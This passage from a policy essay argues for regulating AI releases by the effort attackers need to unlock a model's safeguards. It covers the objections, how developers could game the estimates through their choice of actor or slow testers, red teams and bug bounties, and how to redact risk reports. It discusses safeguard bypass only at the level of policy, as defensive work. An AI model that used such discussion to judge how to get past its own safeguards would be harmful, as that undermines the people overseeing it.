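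Companies that test with strong elicitation could catch the first model under the existing rules, but in doing so they already use an effort threshold. If a company releases a model because it stayed below 60 after 100 hours of work, the company has in practice decided that 100 hours is enough. Publishing the figure would let outsiders ask whether real attackers might spend 200 hours.

An explicit threshold would also reward safeguards that last. Refusal training and data filtering can produce the same score on a test, although filtering is much harder to undo. A company that only has to show a low score has little reason to pay for filtering, but requiring a breakout time of at least a year would give it one.

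Officials can also compare estimates of effort with their own plans. A health ministry with even a rough estimate of 18 months can see that a three-year programme would finish too late. It couldn't work out how quickly to prepare from a score of 45.

### Objections and replies

Nobody can estimate unlocking effort precisely, and a wrong official estimate might do more harm than admitting ignorance. Anthropic abandoned its sixfold buffer for roughly this reason. Supporters can reply that a capability threshold has the same uncertainty, because a company that declares a model safe still has to assume that attackers won't get much more out of it. A regulator could also use broad bands, such as hours, months and years, so that errors of a factor of three would matter only near the boundaries.

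An effort threshold would probably be more reliable as an additional reason to refuse a release than as grounds for approving one. A single success in ten hours is enough to put a model in the lowest effort band. A failed attempt isn't enough to put an open-weight model in the highest, because testers would have to rule out success even after years of work by everyone who might download it.

Companies could also game the result through their choice of actor. A developer that assumes a novice with a laptop will report a far longer breakout time than one that assumes a team of engineers. A regulator can prevent this by choosing the actors itself and asking for a separate figure for each. Half-hearted testing is harder to prevent. Under an effort threshold, a developer benefits from slow testers because the extra time they take makes the model look safer.

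Independent testers who earn more when they succeed would have a better incentive. Companies already pay outsiders who find bypasses, through bug bounties. Anthropic plans to improve its own red team until it finds more potential bypasses than all its bounty participants combined. A regulator could use a similar comparison to check testers. If outsiders unlock a model in a week after the company's team has failed for a month, the company's estimates deserve little trust.

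A third objection is that effort thresholds would block harmless models. With enough data and compute, a strong team can teach almost any general model something dangerous, so a rule that assumes a rich enough actor would block every useful model. The usual answer is to count only the effort the model saves compared with what was available at a fixed earlier date. If a team needs 1,000 hours with the model and 1,100 without it, blocking the release protects almost nobody.

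Finally, published breakout times can help attackers. They show which model takes the least effort to unlock, and a report of success shows that it can be done. This adds little when safeguards fail within minutes, because attackers will soon discover that themselves. The risk is greater when success took a team months, since other groups might never have started without knowing that it was possible.

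Testers could give the exact figures and methods to a regulator and publish only the band. This would protect the details but make it harder for outsiders to notice a careless or dishonest estimate. Anthropic's Risk Reports are a partial precedent. The company may remove dangerous details from the public version, but it has to disclose that each redaction exists, and at least 200 employees receive the full report. In some cases it also has to give outside reviewers a nearly unredacted version and let them publish their disagreements.
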